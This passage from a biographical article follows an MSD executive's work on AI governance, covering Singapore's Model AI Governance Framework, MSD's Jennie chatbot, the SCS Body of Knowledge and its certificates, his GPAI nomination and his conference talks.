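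The organisers did not ask to see any company's test results, and their main report lists MSD's use case only as "Confidential". The pilot therefore shows that MSD was willing to let an outside firm examine iRAP, but not how well iRAP performed. No source connects Widjaja with the test.

Widjaja's teams are likely to have much more to assess. In April 2026 MSD (2026) announced a deal with Google Cloud, worth up to $1 billion over several years, to introduce AI agents in research, manufacturing, sales and corporate departments. An agent is harder to assess than the attrition model, which only produced a score. An agent's abilities depend on the programs it can use, and a company may change those, or the underlying model, after an assessment. MSD's promise of continuous monitoring is therefore at least as important as the first check. There are no public figures for how many systems his teams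 have assessed, how many failed or how often they repeat the work.

It is also unclear how independent the assessors are. Widjaja leads both AI science and AI governance, and in 2022 his teams were building AI products. Assessors who work beside engineers can understand a system and raise problems early, but this arrangement could also leave one executive responsible for both advancing AI and slowing it down. In another of PDPC's case studies, the bank HSBC had a separate team validate its models, and the executive who approved its loan model first checked that the developers had addressed that team's concerns. MSD may have a similar arrangement, but no public source describes one or states whether Widjaja's assessors can stop a system from going into use.

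## Public, professional and speaking roles in Singapore, 2019 to 2026

Outside MSD, Widjaja has worked mainly on the guidance that Singapore's government and computing profession offer to companies that use AI. His biographies credit him with contributing to the Model AI Governance Framework and to the SCS Body of Knowledge, a reference document on AI ethics and governance. They also mention an office in SCS and a nomination to an international AI partnership. Documents written by others describe these projects in some detail but seldom name him, so his share of the work is less clear.

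### The Model AI Governance Framework

Singapore launched the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2019 and issued a second edition (PDPC, 2020) a year later. The framework is voluntary, and companies can adopt only the parts that suit them, but following it does not excuse them from any law. The second edition is for organisations that use AI on a large scale, not for those whose office software gains an AI feature in an update. PDPC also advises companies to consider a method without AI if the cost of using AI ethically would outweigh the benefits.

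The guidance covers four areas: internal governance, human involvement in decisions, operations management, and communication with stakeholders. Internal governance means deciding who is responsible for AI and how they will control its risks. Mastercard, for example, scores each proposed use for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council that includes its chief data, privacy and information security officers. Low-risk projects go ahead without that review. This saves effort, but the council will never see a dangerous project that someone has scored as low-risk.

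MSD's attrition model was an exercise in deciding how much to involve humans. PDPC suggests considering the probability and severity of harm, whether the harm can be undone, and whether a person could realistically step in. It also warns that some risks appear only across a group. For example, if enough investors follow the same stock recommendations, they may all buy and sell at once and unsettle the market, even though each recommendation does little harm by itself.

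Under operations management, a company should know where its data came from and how they might be biased, check that its models can handle unexpected inputs, and keep records that let someone else examine the work. Under communication, it should tell people when it is using AI and how this may affect them, and give them a way to have a person review an important decision. PDPC suggests that companies disclose as much about these decisions as they would if a person had made them alone.

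The framework is close to the light self-regulation that Widjaja favoured in 2018, and a company that ignores it faces no direct penalty. The framework can, however, make good behaviour easier for willing companies by giving them a method to start from.

IMDA has since extended the framework to generative AI, which produces material such as text and images, and in 2026 to AI agents. Agents make it harder to decide how people should be involved, because one agent might search a database, draft an order and send it to a supplier, and a company may want a person to approve only the last step.

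### What MSD and Widjaja contributed

PDPC thanks 38 organisations and groups for feedback on the framework, including MSD's Singapore branch, but names no individuals. MSD also supplied an example for the section on communication, an internal chatbot called Jennie that answered employees' questions about IT. Before releasing it, MSD's user experience team studied how employees phrased their questions and what sort of answer satisfied them. MSD told users on the landing page that Jennie was an AI system and still in beta. After three unsatisfactory answers, the chatbot passed the request and the chat log to support staff.

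The limit of three seems sensible. If Jennie satisfied half of the remaining users at each attempt, 12 or 13 out of 100 would still need help after three attempts. A fourth attempt would help only about six of them, while the others waited longer for a person. In practice it would probably help even fewer, because the questions left over are the hard ones.

MSD was therefore open with its employees about a chatbot, where they had far less to lose than with the attrition model.

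According to IMDA's *List of organizations featured in the Model Framework*, the framework and its compendium of case studies each feature eight organisations, and MSD is the only one in both. This is better evidence of involvement than the acknowledgements, because sending in comments can take an afternoon, while a published example requires a company to describe an internal project to outsiders. Widjaja told Computer Weekly that MSD had also contributed to the Implementation and Self-Assessment Guide for Organisations, which IMDA and PDPC developed with the World Economic Forum so that companies could compare their practices with the framework. This claim relies on his account, though it would be consistent with MSD's other involvement.

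Widjaja's part in the framework is less clear. SingHealth Academy described him as a contributor in 2019, before the second edition came out, so he had either worked on the first edition or commented while PDPC was preparing the second. One of his team's specialities at the time was language processing, the technology behind a chatbot, so it is plausible that he was involved with Jennie, but no document connects him with it. Most likely he was one of several MSD employees who gave feedback on the company's behalf. He told Computer Weekly that the partnership with the government had been an honour "for our team".

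His biographies also credit him with work on Singapore's skills framework for data and AI careers, a guide to jobs in the field and the skills they require. They do not describe his contribution.

### The Body of Knowledge

SCS launched the Body of Knowledge, which is based on the second edition of the framework, on 16 October 2020. The launch announcement (The Tech Revolutionist, 2020) describes it as a "living document" for business leaders and IT professionals, with examples of good and bad AI outcomes. More than 60 people from several disciplines contributed to it. In *Opening Speech by Minister S Iswaran*, the communications minister argued that businesses also needed advice from people proficient in AI ethics and governance.

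SCS and IMDA had earlier set up a committee to oversee the document. Singapore Computer Society's *AI Ethics & Governance Steering Committee* lists eleven people, not including Widjaja. The society's president, Chong Yoke Sin, is chair, and Yeong Zee Kin of IMDA and PDPC is co-chair. One of the committee's aims was to help develop law or regulation on AI, so its founders evidently did not expect voluntary guidance to always be enough.

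Widjaja's biographies from 2023 to 2025 call him an author of the Body of Knowledge, and the latest says he contributed to it. None identifies his chapter, and SCS did not name the contributors in its launch announcement. The earliest dated biography to mention his authorship is from October 2023, a month after SCS issued version 1.1, so he could have written for the original, the revision or both. The original alone had more than 60 contributors, so his share was probably small.

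Privacy World's *Singapore Strengthens Her Commitment to Responsible AI* (2024) attributes the revision to new risks from generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Version 2.0 followed on 22 August 2024, covering both older and generative AI and extending the discussion from banking to healthcare, law, education and other sectors. Privacy World also describes the early document as written by developers for developers. This is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, in which SCS described a varied group of authors and put business leaders first among the readers, so the later change in authorship was probably smaller than Privacy World suggests.

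Raju Chellam, the document's editor-in-chief, goes further than the framework by recommending that organisations appoint a Chief AI Ethics Officer to be accountable for AI and handle complaints about it (*In the AI of the Beholder*, National University of Singapore website). MSD had created a more junior post of this kind by 2020.

### Courses, certificates and the SCS chapter

The Singapore Computer Society (SCS) has based certificates at several levels on the Body of Knowledge. It runs the professional certificate with Nanyang Technological University (NTU), and NTU's *Certificate in AI Ethics and Governance* includes an overview of the document. The course had trained about 120 people and certified 80 by about the end of 2021, according to the society's *SCS Scores New Milestones in AI Ethics and Governance*.

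In 2022, Widjaja told Computer Weekly that he was vice-president of SCS's AI and Robotics Chapter, stressing that he held the role in a personal capacity. He said the chapter focused on accrediting tertiary institutions to teach AI ethics and governance as part of their curriculum. He wanted students to consider ethics while they were learning to build AI, which is earlier than most of the safeguards he had set out at MSD would apply.

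SCS had signed an agreement to do this on 15 October 2021 with Singapore's five polytechnics and its Institute of Technical Education, which provides vocational training. From April 2022 the institutions would add AI ethics to an existing AI literacy programme in every discipline, reaching an expected 35,000 students a year. They would also offer an associate-level certificate in more than 20 diplomas, with a target of at least 2,000 certificates a year. SCS did not credit the chapter or Widjaja in its report of the agreement, so his role in negotiating it is unknown.

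Singapore Polytechnic's *281 School of Computing students earn AI Ethics and Governance Certification* (2025) reports that 281 computing students, or 99 per cent, completed the associate certificate in the second semester of the 2024/25 academic year. If all six institutions had certified that many students once a year, the total would be 1,686, somewhat short of the target, and if they had done so every semester, it would be 3,372. The target therefore looks realistic, but one school's figures cannot show whether the institutions have met it.

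The pass rate also suggests that the certificate introduces the subject but screens out few students. Students watch recorded lectures and take the assessments in their own time, which makes it easy to teach large numbers. It is less certain that a graduate would notice a biased model at work two years later, or object to it if their manager was in a hurry. A better test of the programme would be to give a flawed project to graduates and to similar students who had not taken the course, then compare how many in each group found the flaw.

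Widjaja still held the vice-presidency in August 2024, according to IMDA. His biographies from GovWare in October 2025 and from Asia Tech x Singapore don't mention it, but this is weak evidence that he had stepped down, because both are shorter than the earlier ones and also omit his start-up work. His biographies list no teaching post, so his role in education appears to have been organising and accrediting courses.

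### The expert certificate

In 2022 Widjaja reached expert level, the highest level of the certification in AI ethics and governance. Big Data World Asia described him in 2023 as "one of only two professionals" to do so in 2022, while IMDA put the number at three in its 2024 biography. Both figures come from speaker biographies that don't name the others, but by either count he was among the first few. He may have written the first version before a third person qualified, and the 2023 conference may have reused it.

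It is harder to judge how much the certificate adds to the evidence of his expertise. To keep its certification objective, SCS had set up an evaluation board and an appeals board, with former attorney-general V K Rajah heading the appeals board. But the society's own president chaired the evaluation board, and Widjaja was an officer of one of the society's chapters and, according to his biographies, had helped write the document behind the certificates. The people assessing him may well have been colleagues, as is common in a new field where few others are qualified to judge, though none of this suggests that he didn't deserve the award.

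### The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence

IMDA's 2024 biography describes Widjaja as one of Singapore's nominated representatives to the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that draws on nominated experts. He was more likely one of these experts than a diplomat, since he works for a company. His October 2023 biography does not mention the nomination, so he was probably nominated between then and the 2024 biography.

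In July 2024, GPAI's members merged it with the AI work of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. GovWare and Asia Tech x Singapore both describe Widjaja's GPAI role in the present tense after that date. He may have kept the role after the merger, or the descriptions may be out of date. His biographies do not mention any GPAI working group or report he contributed to.

### Talks, press and online writing

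Widjaja's talks have mostly been about how an organisation should decide where to use AI. For his 2019 SingHealth Academy talk, *Responsible AI in Practice*, he proposed to discuss which decisions AI should take over, how anyone would notice that a system was biased, and whether there was a better way to obtain consent than asking people to accept terms and conditions. He planned to base the talk on companies' experience with PDPC's framework. He discussed consent again in 2022, when he told Computer Weekly that healthcare providers would need to extend informed consent to cover patients' interactions with AI systems.

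On 11 October 2023, Widjaja appeared twice at Big Data World Asia, part of Singapore Technology Week. One session was about whether AI was making a real difference to businesses, and the other was a panel on the path from machine learning to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He also spoke at IMDA's session on AI safety practices on 27 August 2024, which covered AI governance and ethics, AI safety in healthcare, and open language models for South-East Asia. The only other speaker was Qian Liu, a language model researcher at Sea AI Lab, so Widjaja presumably covered the first two topics.

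Widjaja's GovWare session on 22 October 2025 was titled *Promise, Probabilities, or Ponzi: Whither Security In Rationalising AI?* The word "Ponzi" raises the possibility that some of the enthusiasm for AI was hollow. That would fit his 2022 complaint about hype that "overpromises or glosses over the challenges", though the organisers may have chosen the title. He was also a speaker at Asia Tech x Singapore, probably in 2026.

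According to two of his biographies, the *Business Times*, *TODAY* and the *Sydney Morning Herald* have featured him. Neither biography gives dates or headlines, and "featured" could mean anything from a profile to a single quotation.

He has also written on Medium and Quora. SingHealth Academy credited him in 2019 with more than 1,000 Quora answers on data science, analytics and AI, and most of these must date from before his public roles in AI governance. IMDA gave the same figure in 2024, probably because he had stopped counting rather than because he had written few answers since.
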